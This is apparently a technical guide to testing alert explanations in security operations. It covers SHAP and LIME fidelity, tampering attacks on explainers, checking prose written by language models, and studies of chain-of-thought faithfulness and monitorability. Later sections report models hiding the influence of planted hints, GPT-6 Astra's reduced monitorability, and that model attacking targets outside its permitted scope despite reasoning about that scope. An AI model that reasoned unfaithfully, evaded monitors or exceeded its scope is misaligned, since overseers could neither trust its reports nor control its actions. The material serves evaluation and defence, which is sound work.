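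An exact method is a better reference than a second approximation. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) compares SHAP with VoTE-XAI, a tool whose explanations follow logically from the model. VoTE-XAI looks for a minimal set of features that guarantees the verdict whatever values the others take. For the worked alert, that set is S alone, because S keeps the score at 0.55 or more. But SHAP measures the size of each feature's contribution, so a different ranking alone would not prove SHAP wrong.

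### Resistance to tampering

Published attacks can detach an explanation from the model's decision. Warnecke and colleagues reviewed three kinds:

| Result of the attack | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| The verdict is wrong but the explanation still looks like the original one | The model's parameters, and control of the input |
| The verdict is unchanged but the explanation is misleading | The model's parameters, and control of the input |
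| LIME or SHAP hides what the model really relies on | Control of the system that answers the explainer's queries |

An outside attacker would usually have to steal or closely copy the model to get the access in the first two rows. The third row is more relevant to a dishonest supplier or an insider. Nadeem and colleagues add that an attacker may interfere during training or after deployment, and can use explanations that have not been tampered with to find a detector's weaknesses. A SOC should therefore restrict access to explanations as well as to the model.

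Results on images carry over only partly to security. An image can change by an amount too small to see, but a yes/no feature has to switch completely, and careless changes to a program may stop it working. Warnecke and colleagues thought attackers could probably adapt the methods, but said this needed more research. They rated all six explainers weak on robustness, though they acknowledged that the threat was hard to assess.

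In later tests, Shreekumar and colleagues altered phishing data to try to change the explanations but not the verdicts. The verdict stayed the same in nearly every case. The average similarity between the old and new explanations was 0.754 for their own system, XSEC, and 0.131 for LIME, where 1 means the same direction. But LIME's explanations vary between runs even without an attack, and the researchers don't report how much of the change came from that, so the results are only suggestive.

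Protocol rules seem to offer limited protection. In El-Mahmoud and colleagues' evasion test, repairing the altered events to follow those rules cut one attack's success rate from 63.7% to 51.5% and another's from 74.6% to 58.8%, at one attack strength. These attacks targeted verdicts rather than explanations, and an attacker who planned for the repair might do better.

A tester can check for tampering without building an attack:

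- Make small, valid changes to recorded alerts, keep those whose score barely moves, and compare the change in the explanation with the change between ordinary repeat runs.
- Run a removal test on individual alerts, especially those whose explanation looks unusually reassuring. If the score hardly moves without the top features, the explanation may have come loose from the detector.
- Send the same recorded events through the live detector and through the copy that the explainer queries. The scores should match.

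Even if a detector's scores match on real events, its supplier may have made it treat the explainer's artificial copies differently. For a bought detector, the SOC should therefore also check explanations against recorded events, for example by counting how often other events with the same top features raised an alarm.

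## Testing explanations written by language models

Some SOC assistants use a language model to explain an alert in prose. Because the model imitates human writing, its explanations sound plausible whether or not they are correct, so checking that one looks right is a weak test. Prose also has no attribution scores, so the tester must first work out what the text claims.

The text may explain a separate detector's alarm, or the assistant may have read the logs and reached its own verdict. Suppose an assistant writes this note about the worked alert:

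> A document launched a script at 23:42. Two minutes later the machine contacted a domain registered last week. The user had failed to log in nine times that evening. The detector raised the alarm because a script and a new domain occurred together. The alert should be escalated because this looks like a malicious attachment.

A tester can check three claims here:

- The cited events are in the logs.
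- The recommendation follows from those events.
- The stated reasons produced the verdict.

### Checking cited events against the logs

1. Split the note into single claims, each about one event or one property of an event.
2. Look for each claim in the source logs, by machine, account and time.
3. Mark it as supported, contradicted or absent. (An event may be absent because the SOC doesn't collect that kind of record.)
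4. Divide the number of contradicted and absent claims by the total.

The note makes five such claims: the script, its time, the contact two minutes later, the domain's registration date and the failed log-ins. If the logs confirm the first four and contain no failed log-ins, the unsupported share is 1/5, or 0.20. A tester who counted each of the first three sentences as one claim would get 1/3, so the SOC has to set a rule for splitting notes into claims before it compares assistants.

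Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, use the supported share as a fidelity score. If $C$ is the set of claims in a report and $E$ the set of facts in the evidence, then

$$F = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\mathbf{1}[c \in E]$$

and the unsupported share is $1 - F$. Their system, DeepFaith, turns the output of an attack-detection system into incident reports and rewrites any report that scores below 0.8. In a test network with simulated attacks, 32% of claims were unsupported when the language model had an ordinary prompt, and 8% with DeepFaith. The worked note scores exactly 0.80, so it would pass with its invented log-ins. Even at 8%, about a third of five-claim reports would contain at least one unsupported claim if errors were independent. The SOC should therefore also count the notes that contain any.

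These results are for the researchers' own system, which ran on LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023. With four smaller models, the unsupported share was 10% to 16%. A bigger limitation is that $E$ comes from the detection system and its explainer, not from the raw logs. If the explainer picked the wrong events, a report that repeated them would still get the highest possible score.

A note can also leave things out. Phan and colleagues found that reports filled in from a fixed template had an error rate of 5.2% for invented events but 22.5% for missing critical evidence. A tester can catch omissions by listing the essential events before reading the note.

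### Checking that the recommendation follows

The tester checks the recommendation by deleting the unsupported claims and giving the remaining facts to an analyst who hasn't seen the note. The analyst makes a triage decision and lists harmless events that could have left the same records. In the example alert, the remaining facts are the script and the new domain. If 90 of 200 past events with both features were attacks, it is reasonable to escalate the alert but not to call it a "confirmed compromise".

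Recommendations to close an alert need more care, because an assistant may treat an empty search as evidence that nothing happened. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded enterprise logs and had assistants investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of which belonged to attacks. They compared five ways of organising an assistant built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and each dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. One of the five, ReAct, uses each search result to guide the next search. It dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, and 30.3% when at least one search returned records.

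An empty search doesn't show that an alert is benign, even when the explanation is right that "the search found no related activity". The five approaches together dismissed alerts 1,148 times after empty searches, and 211 of those dismissals (18.4%) were of attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so an alert dismissed after an empty search was about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random.

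Asking the assistant to review its own reasoning introduced more errors than it fixed. One self-review procedure corrected 16 wrong verdicts but overturned 79 right ones, and another corrected 25 but overturned 132. Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which a separate agent challenges the proposed verdict and another decides, which cut missed attacks to 3.1%. It's hard to know how much this would help with subtler attacks, because two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no benign ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed only 2.2% of attacks.

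### Checking that the stated reasons drove the verdict

To test this claim, the tester changes a part of the input that the explanation gives as a reason and checks that the verdict changes, then changes a part it doesn't mention and checks that the verdict stays the same. If the note explains a detector's alarm, the tester reruns only the detector, not the language model. The example note attributes the alarm to the script and the new domain, but the removal test showed that the alarm continues without those two features and stops without sensor 7. The note doesn't mention sensor 7, so it misdescribes the detector, although four of its five cited facts are correct and its advice to escalate is sensible.

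If the note explains the assistant's own verdict, the tester edits the records and reruns the assistant. The edit has to be consistent everywhere, so a new registration date for the domain must appear in the alert and in any lookup tool. The assistant may also give different answers to the same input, so each version needs several runs. Here are some invented results:

| Change to the input | Stated in the note? | Escalations in 20 runs |
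|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19 |
| Domain is eight years old | Yes | 18 |
| Script is a signed backup tool | Yes | 17 |
| Both of these | Yes | 16 |
| Detector's score is 0.40 instead of 0.90 | No | 6 |

The fourth row matters because either reason might be enough on its own. Chance could easily explain a fall from 19 to 16, but not a fall from 19 to 6. This assistant mostly followed the detector's score and then wrote an explanation about attachments. An analyst who took the note as a second opinion would be counting the detector's score twice.

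*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, a 2024 paper, cites the objection that tests of this kind measure whether a model's outputs are consistent rather than how the model works internally. This does limit what the tests prove, but it matters less to a SOC, which mainly needs to know which changes to an alert would change the verdict.

### GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20B against SHAP and LIME

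In *Can LLMs Explain AI?*, Freitas, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models explain another model's predictions. They trained random forests on three intrusion data sets, with 6, 9 and 41 features. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model that runs locally, received a description of the forest and its features, 50 rows of data and 50 predictions, and had to explain which features most influenced the predictions. The fidelity score was the share of the language model's top three features that also appeared in the top three of SHAP or LIME.

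| Data set | Random choice | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 features | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 9 features | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 41 features | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Average over the seven classes | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The random column is not from the paper but is calculated from the number of features. GPT-OSS-20B did no better than chance overall, and GPT-5 did about twice as well. On the first data set, both models gave weight to the user agent, the text a browser uses to identify itself, although its SHAP importance was close to zero. The models had no access to the forest itself and only 50 rows of data, so they probably relied on what the feature names suggested.

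Freitas and colleagues report that fidelity improved substantially when the prompt included the SHAP and LIME results, but they give no score for that condition. Some improvement was almost guaranteed because the prompt contained the reference answers. They also did not run a removal test, so all these scores measure only agreement with two explainers whose results could be inaccurate for the forest.

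A SOC can test whether a language model's explanation follows the attributions by swapping two of their values. When the prompt contains the worked alert's Shapley values, the explanation should name sensor 7 first. After the tester swaps the values of S and N, it should name the night-time log-in first. If the explanation stresses the script and the domain both times, the language model is not using the values. If the explanation does follow the attributions, they still need their own fidelity test.

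The preference findings come from a separate part of the study. All 38 participants saw three explanations of the six-feature detector, and picked the most useful:

- GPT-5 with SHAP and LIME: 22 participants.
- GPT-OSS-20B with SHAP and LIME: 13.
- SHAP and LIME charts alone: 3.

Only 6 of the 38 participants rated their knowledge of security as advanced or specialist. When asked which explanations suited a technical audience, with more than one choice allowed, 21 chose the charts, 19 chose GPT-5's text and 23 chose GPT-OSS-20B's, so the advantage of prose nearly disappeared. The researchers left out unaided language-model text because of its poor fidelity. That was reasonable, but it means nobody knows whether participants liked the text for its attributions or would have liked invented explanations equally well. The study did not test whether analysts make better decisions with such text.

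### Hint tests of stated reasoning

Many recent models write out a chain of thought, a step-by-step account of their reasoning, before answering. Researchers often treat it as an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 papers using chain of thought also described it as a way to make models interpretable.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether chains of thought reveal what influenced a model's answer by planting a cue in the prompt, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The cue systematically influenced the answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned it. The models they tested predate today's reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other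 models do.

More often can still be seldom. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with published weights and 498 questions:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
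2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases where the answer changed to the hinted one.
4. Count how many chains of thought acknowledge relying on the hint.

Step 3 left 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, as the judge, found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of them, and the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A second method searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

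| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, by Sonnet | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer came from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The second row shows how much the measured rate depends on the judge. A chain of thought that mentions the professor but argues for the answer on other grounds matches a keyword without admitting that the professor's opinion decided the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues' test. Young attributes the higher score to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Because the rates vary this much between tests and judges, no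 single rate can be taken as a measure of a model's fidelity.

A keyword count also found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt asked for one option and not for reasons, so brevity may explain much of the gap. Either way, an analyst who sees only the final answer may miss information in the chain of thought.

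Some answers would have changed without the hint, and a fair score shouldn't expect the model to credit the hint for those. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) corrects for this:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{P(\text{monitor attributes the answer to the hint} \mid \text{hinted answer})}{R},\; 1\right)$$

Both quantities refer to runs with the hint, and $R$ is the minimum share of hinted answers that the hint caused. A SOC could use the same score with a comment planted in the ticket, such as "a senior analyst closed this as benign". Suppose the assistant closes 10 of 100 attack alerts without the comment and 50 with it. The comment caused at least 40 of the 50 closures, so $R$ is 0.80. If the assistant attributes the closure to the comment in 20 of the 50 notes, the score is 0.40/0.80, or 0.50.

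Models also give unfaithful reasoning when prompts contain no planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested for this on standard benchmarks. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time. A SOC could ask its assistant whether alert 1 is more urgent than alert 2, and then whether alert 2 is more urgent than alert 1. If the assistant answers yes both times, at least one set of reasons is a rationalisation.

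### Reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor can detect what a model is doing. In the tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol acted as the monitor. It saw the model's chain of thought, its actions or both, and answered a question about the model's behaviour, such as whether a planted hint had influenced the answer. The score combines how often the monitor detects the behaviour when it is present with how often it rules it out when it is absent, so a monitor can't score well by flagging everything.

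When the monitor was given only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them nearly empty. Much of the gap closed when they were longer, but it remained in two test environments. There, the intervention changed Astra's answers while its chain of thought gave a rationale that seemed independent of the intervention, much as in the 2023 experiments. In two environments, however, Astra's final answers cited the intervention more often than its predecessor's did.

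OpenAI says that its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in unrelated text. But the lower scores just described came from tests without this instruction, which are closer to a SOC's situation.

The system card also includes a UK AI Security Institute result showing the opposite problem, where the model's stated reasoning includes a consideration that doesn't determine its action. In a subset of simulated cyber exercises, Astra's chain of thought always included reasoning about the permitted scope, but the model often attacked targets outside it.

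### What an incomplete account is good for

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that critics apply too strict a standard. METR, which evaluates AI systems, says its experiments suggest that a chain of thought might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. It compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning. A model that needs the scratchpad has to write down at least some of its real work. OpenAI found that Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models without any chain of thought, which weakens this argument somewhat.

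*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a more direct measure. It scores whether a person can follow a model's written reasoning and whether that reasoning contains everything needed to reach the same answer. Several leading models of the time scored well. But a polished rationalisation could also score well, since it too leads a reader to the answer. The researchers present their measure as a complement to adversarial tests.

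METR's argument seems right for monitoring, which can tolerate gaps. If a SOC reviewed 100 verdicts that a planted comment had changed, and the assistant acknowledged the comment at Young's average rate, the reviewers would find about 70 of them. That would make it well worth keeping the chains of thought for audits. An analyst judging a single alert can check the comment if the chain of thought mentions it, but if it doesn't, a comment may still have changed the verdict.

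## Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions

An explanation can describe the detector accurately and still leave an analyst making the same mistakes. To measure whether an explanation helps, an experimenter gives people cases with known answers, varies only what the screen shows, and counts the mistakes. Few researchers have run such experiments with security staff, so most participants have been lay people judging things like reviews, loans or plates of food.

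| Outcome | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model's output | People say what the detector will do with an input | Someone who can predict the detector may still accept its mistakes |
| Decision accuracy | Share of final decisions that are right | One kind of error can rise while another falls |
| Over-reliance | Share of the AI's wrong verdicts that people accept | Some people would have made the same mistake unaided |
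| Under-reliance | Share of the AI's right verdicts that people reject | It is zero if people accept everything |
| Time | Minutes from opening an alert to deciding | Faster decisions may mean less checking |
| Workload | A rating of mental effort | Less effort may also mean less checking |
| Stated trust | A rating of "I trust this AI" | Trust in a wrong verdict does harm |

### A hundred alerts

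Suppose a detector judges 100 alerts and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. People accept or reject each verdict, and rejecting a wrong one counts as a right decision.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 72 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Accuracy | (72 + 8)/100 = 80% | (78 + 3)/100 = 81% |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 85% |
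| Under-reliance | 10% | 2.5% |

With explanations, accuracy rises by one point to 81%, but people catch only 3 of the detector's 20 mistakes, down from 8. They accept 95 of the 100 verdicts, and accepting all of them unread would have given 80% accuracy. An experimenter who reported only accuracy would miss this and call the explanations a small success.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is. With explanations, staff accept five more wrong verdicts and reject six fewer right ones. If accepting a wrong verdict is $c$ times as harmful as rejecting a right one, total harm falls only when $5c < 6$, or $c < 1.2$. In a SOC, $c$ is probably far higher when the wrong verdict is "benign", because accepting it means missing an attack. Accepting a wrong "malicious" verdict usually wastes an investigation. The experimenter should therefore report over-reliance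 separately for the two verdicts.

The result also depends on how often the AI is right. Write $p$ for the share of right verdicts, $o$ for over-reliance and $u$ for under-reliance:

$$\text{accuracy} = p(1 - u) + (1 - p)(1 - o)$$

With the rates in the table, explanations raise accuracy only if the detector is right more than 77% of the time. If it is right 95% of the time, explanations would raise accuracy from 87.5% to 93.4%. At 50%, they would lower it from 65% to 56%. Experimenters often include extra wrong verdicts to have enough to study, so their accuracy figures don't apply to the live detector. They can put the live detector's $p$ into the formula, although people who see fewer mistakes may also become less careful.

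Over-reliance includes mistakes that people would have made without the AI. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) separates these out by recording a person's judgement before and after the AI's recommendation. A negative consultation is when someone gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and a positive consultation is when someone replaces a wrong answer with the AI's right one. If people had already reached the detector's wrong verdict on 6 of the 17 alerts, the other 11 would be negative consultations.

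Asking people for a first judgement can change the outcome. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Green and Chen in which people did best when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. A SOC should use this design only if its live tool will also ask analysts to decide first. Otherwise, it can measure how often people make these mistakes on their own by having a group work without the AI.

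### Predicting the model's output

In forward simulation, people predict the model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran such a test with 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics:

1. The students studied 16 inputs with the model's predictions but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the original 16 again, this time with explanations.
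4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The score is the gain in accuracy between steps 2 and 4. The explained inputs differed from the test inputs, since an explanation of a test input could have revealed its answer. Hase and Bansal also balanced the inputs between those the model got right and those it got wrong, so students couldn't do well just by giving the true answer.

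In another version, students saw an input with its prediction and explanation, then had to predict the output after a change to the input. For the worked alert, the experimenter would show the explanation, remove S, and ask whether the detector still raises an alarm.

Hase and Bansal compared five explanation methods on film reviews and on personal records used to predict income. LIME raised students' accuracy on the income records by 11 points, from a baseline of about 71%. A method that compares each input with a similar known case raised accuracy when the input changed by 10 points, from about 63%. Of the 20 gains they reported, only these two were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Practice may also account for part of the gains, because every student saw the explanations last and no group studied the examples twice without them.

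### Why trust and satisfaction cannot stand in for performance

Ratings are much cheaper to collect than decisions, but they can favour the wrong explanation.

Buçinca and colleagues measured both. They showed 102 people photographs of 24 plates of food and asked whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. Eighteen people had no AI, 19 saw only an AI's answer, and 65 saw the answer with an explanation. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised for half the plates, and showed four plates the AI had classed as similar for the other half.

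| | List of ingredients | Similar plates |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Participants who preferred it | 63% | 37% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

The question had only two answers, so anyone who answered wrongly when the AI was wrong had given the AI's answer. This over-reliance was 52% with the ingredient lists and 37% with the similar plates. People preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, so a SOC that chose between the two by questionnaire would have picked the explanation that led people to accept more of the AI's mistakes.

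A separate group of 183 people predicted the AI's answers instead of giving their own. They were right 64% of the time with both kinds of explanation, so this test did not reveal the difference in over-reliance. Most of them preferred the similar plates, while the group making real decisions preferred the other kind of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but can ignore it and take the AI's answer when making a decision.

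The way researchers observe people can affect the result. When 11 other people did the decision task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar plates, as in the prediction task. The researchers suspect that talking made them think harder about the explanations. A SOC that wants analysts' comments should therefore collect them after the analysts finish the alerts used for measurement.

The experiment is less convincing on whether explanations help at all. People's average accuracy was 46% without the AI, 68% with its answer and 74% with an explanation as well, while the AI alone would have scored 75%. The test of the gain from 68% to 74% seems to have treated about 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent, which overstates how certain the gain is. However, Buçinca and colleagues report that they repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

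Ratings also failed to predict results in two other studies. Hase and Bansal's students gave some of their highest ratings to a combination of several methods, which didn't clearly help them predict the model's output. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had participants judge beer reviews with an AI's help. Of those who saw explanations written by an expert, 70% found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence, but the group with explanations was not significantly more accurate.

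### Comparison groups

To find out what the explanation contributes, the experimenter assigns people at random to four groups that work on the same cases:

| Group | What it shows |
|---|---|
| No AI | How well people do alone |
| AI without explanation | How much the verdict helps |
| AI with explanation | How much the explanation adds to the verdict |
| AI with placebo explanation | How much any explanation-like display adds |

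The experimenter should also score the AI's verdicts on their own, which needs no participants. If the live tool shows a confidence score, all three groups with an AI should see it. Otherwise, explanations may seem to help only because people have no other sign of the AI's uncertainty.

A placebo explanation looks like the real one but contains no information about the model. For the worked alert, the experimenter could assign the Shapley values 0.50, 0.175, 0.175 and 0 to the four features at random, keeping the layout and length the same. The experimenter must shuffle the values the same way whether the verdict is right or wrong, because placebos that look more sensible on right verdicts help people spot mistakes, as the random highlights did in Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional system.

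Suppose the placebo group accepts 77 of the 80 right verdicts and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 81% and its over-reliance 80%, nearly the same as with the real explanations. Almost all of the real explanations' effect would come from showing a list of reasons on the screen, regardless of what the reasons were. Without the placebo group, the experimenter might have attributed the whole change to the explainer.

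Such comparisons are rare. In *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, several times as many as Suh and colleagues' keyword search found. Most of the studies lacked a baseline or placebo explanations, and most bore little resemblance to real users and working conditions. They were also hard to reproduce and seldom discussed their limitations. Pičulin and colleagues want higher standards for user studies and less reliance on tests without people. They are right to want higher standards, but a SOC still needs tests without people to check fidelity.

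### What the experiments have found

Many early experiments compared people who had an AI and its explanations with people who had neither. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had online workers estimate apartment prices with the help of simple models that used either two or eight features. According to Bansal and colleagues, the average error was \$331,000 for people alone, \$232,000 for people with a model, and \$200,000 for the model alone. People's estimates improved with a model, but they would have done better by copying the model's estimates. Bansal and colleagues list seven other studies in which the AI did better alone than with a person.

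They argued that such studies leave people little chance to contribute, because the AI is much better than they are. For their experiment, they chose cases on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging beer reviews, judging book reviews and answering logic questions from a law school entrance test. About 100 people completed each condition, and those who did better than the AI earned a bonus.

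On beer reviews, unaided people scored 82% and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw the words that most influenced the answer scored 88%. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, the explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, as in the hundred alerts.

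The researchers also tried an adaptive explanation, which added reasons for the other answer when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on uncertain cases. This could help only if they then found the right answer themselves, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone ($g = -0.23$). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either figure, and the researchers suggested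 shifting attention to other factors.

That comparison could miss a benefit of explanations in some settings, because it is between studies with different tasks, models and participants. Later experiments comparing styles of explanation suggest that such settings exist. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to decide eight loan applications with no AI, with an AI alone, or with one of four styles of explanation. Explanations that scored each feature, as SHAP and LIME do, didn't improve accuracy. Counterfactual explanations, which state what change would have reversed the verdict, did, but participants found them harder to understand. For the worked alert, a counterfactual explanation would be "without sensor 7, there would have been no alarm".

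Matschak and colleagues tested SHAP in March 2025 by asking 200 participants to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than \$15,000. Of these participants, 102 saw SHAP explanations of the AI's recommendations. The researchers altered some of the inputs so that the AI was right only half the time, and participants never learned how well they were doing. On average, each person switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so the AI's advice made their answers less accurate overall.

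The researchers conclude that explanations can increase over-reliance by making the AI seem competent and by shifting responsibility to it. The randomised comparison supports this only weakly. The published correlation between seeing explanations and negative consultations is 0.105, or about 0.3 more negative consultations per person over the twelve cars. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in seven. The stronger results link ratings of trust and responsibility to switching, but participants gave those ratings after the task, so people who had often followed the AI may have rated it more highly for that reason.

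Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies for a new meta-analysis of 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with generative AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI ($g = -0.35$). This time, studies in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone ($p = 0.002$).

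That finding is a reason to test explanations from language models, but it doesn't show that adding an explanation helps, because the baseline was people without any AI. The studies with explanations may also have had better models or easier tasks. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested. They also excluded simple predictive models, so the finding doesn't extend to SHAP scores from a conventional malware detector.

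### When explanations help

People are more likely to catch an AI's mistake if they can check its answer quickly. Suppose an analyst believes that the detector is wrong 20% of the time and that accepting a wrong verdict leads to an hour of extra work. A check that catches every mistake saves an average of 12 minutes per alert, so it is worth doing if it takes 5 minutes but not if it takes 15. An explanation that leads straight to the relevant log entry could shorten the check enough to make it worthwhile, but a chart of feature scores probably couldn't, because the analyst would still have to find the evidence.

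Several results fit this account, although none of these experiments varied how much effort checking took. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, one wrong answer came with pictures of sweet potato fries while the plate held churros, so anyone who compared the pictures could see the mistake. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023), an article by researchers about their own user studies, reports that popular general-purpose explanation methods did not improve people's performance on the real problems they were meant for. It also reports that people matching papers with reviewers did better when similar passages in the submitted paper and the reviewer's profile were highlighted than when they got ordinary model explanations or none. The highlights didn't describe the model, so they had no fidelity to measure, but they showed people the material they needed to judge the match.

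No single explanation format works in every setting. Cau and Spano cite an earlier study of stock trading in which people followed a confident but wrong AI more often when its explanation used examples than when it used features or rules. Examples may help only when people can quickly see that the examples don't match the case.

People also have to be able to recognise a wrong answer. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people and an AI together did better than either alone when people were the better judges ($g = 0.46$), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g = -0.54$). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. On photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Similarly, in Bansal and colleagues' book review task,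 most people could judge the reviews that the AI got wrong, and explanations raised accuracy on those reviews by 5%. These results favour testing on analysts rather than lay people, since analysts may recognise mistakes that others would accept.

Feedback may matter too. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only 10 had any condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The researchers compared people using an AI with the better of the two working alone, and separated the results with explanations by whether participants received feedback:

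| Explanations | Results | $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

People may be able to learn which explanations accompany the AI's mistakes, but only if someone tells them when it was wrong. The typical experiment gave participants about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback. Analysts see far more alerts than that, though they may never learn whether they were right to close one. A SOC could let analysts practise on old alerts with known outcomes before it measures their decisions.

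The evidence for feedback is tentative. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random. The figures also don't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the AI's answer. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every case whether they had been right. These participants outperformed both the AI and unaided people, but they did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

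## What studies of security staff have found

The largest experiment with security-trained people does not support the idea that explanations help analysts more than lay people. *You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026) studied 139 people who worked with an AI on blocking malicious internet domains, using a between-subjects design in which different people worked under different conditions. Explanations did not improve performance or raise trust, and users with security knowledge trusted the AI less after seeing them. The explanations did not make the task feel more demanding.

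The participants' comments suggest a reason. They had their own criteria for judging a domain, so seeing where the AI drew the line may have made them doubt it. For example, an analyst who always checks the registration date first might lose confidence in an AI that gives most weight to the length of the name.

People may have said they trusted the AI less but kept following it, as the paper's title suggests. If lower trust had led them to reject more of the AI's wrong verdicts, performance should have improved, unless they also rejected more of its right ones.

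The experiment could have missed a small benefit. A study with 139 people divided evenly between two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, and a smaller chance if there are more groups. A small benefit could still matter to a SOC that handles thousands of alerts a day.

### Two experiments that report gains

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, reports much better results. Rajhans, the paper's only author, is a senior manager at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security each triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each of these displays:

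- **Confidence:** a bar showing how sure the AI was.
- **Rationale:** two or three sentences of reasons, written by a GPT model.
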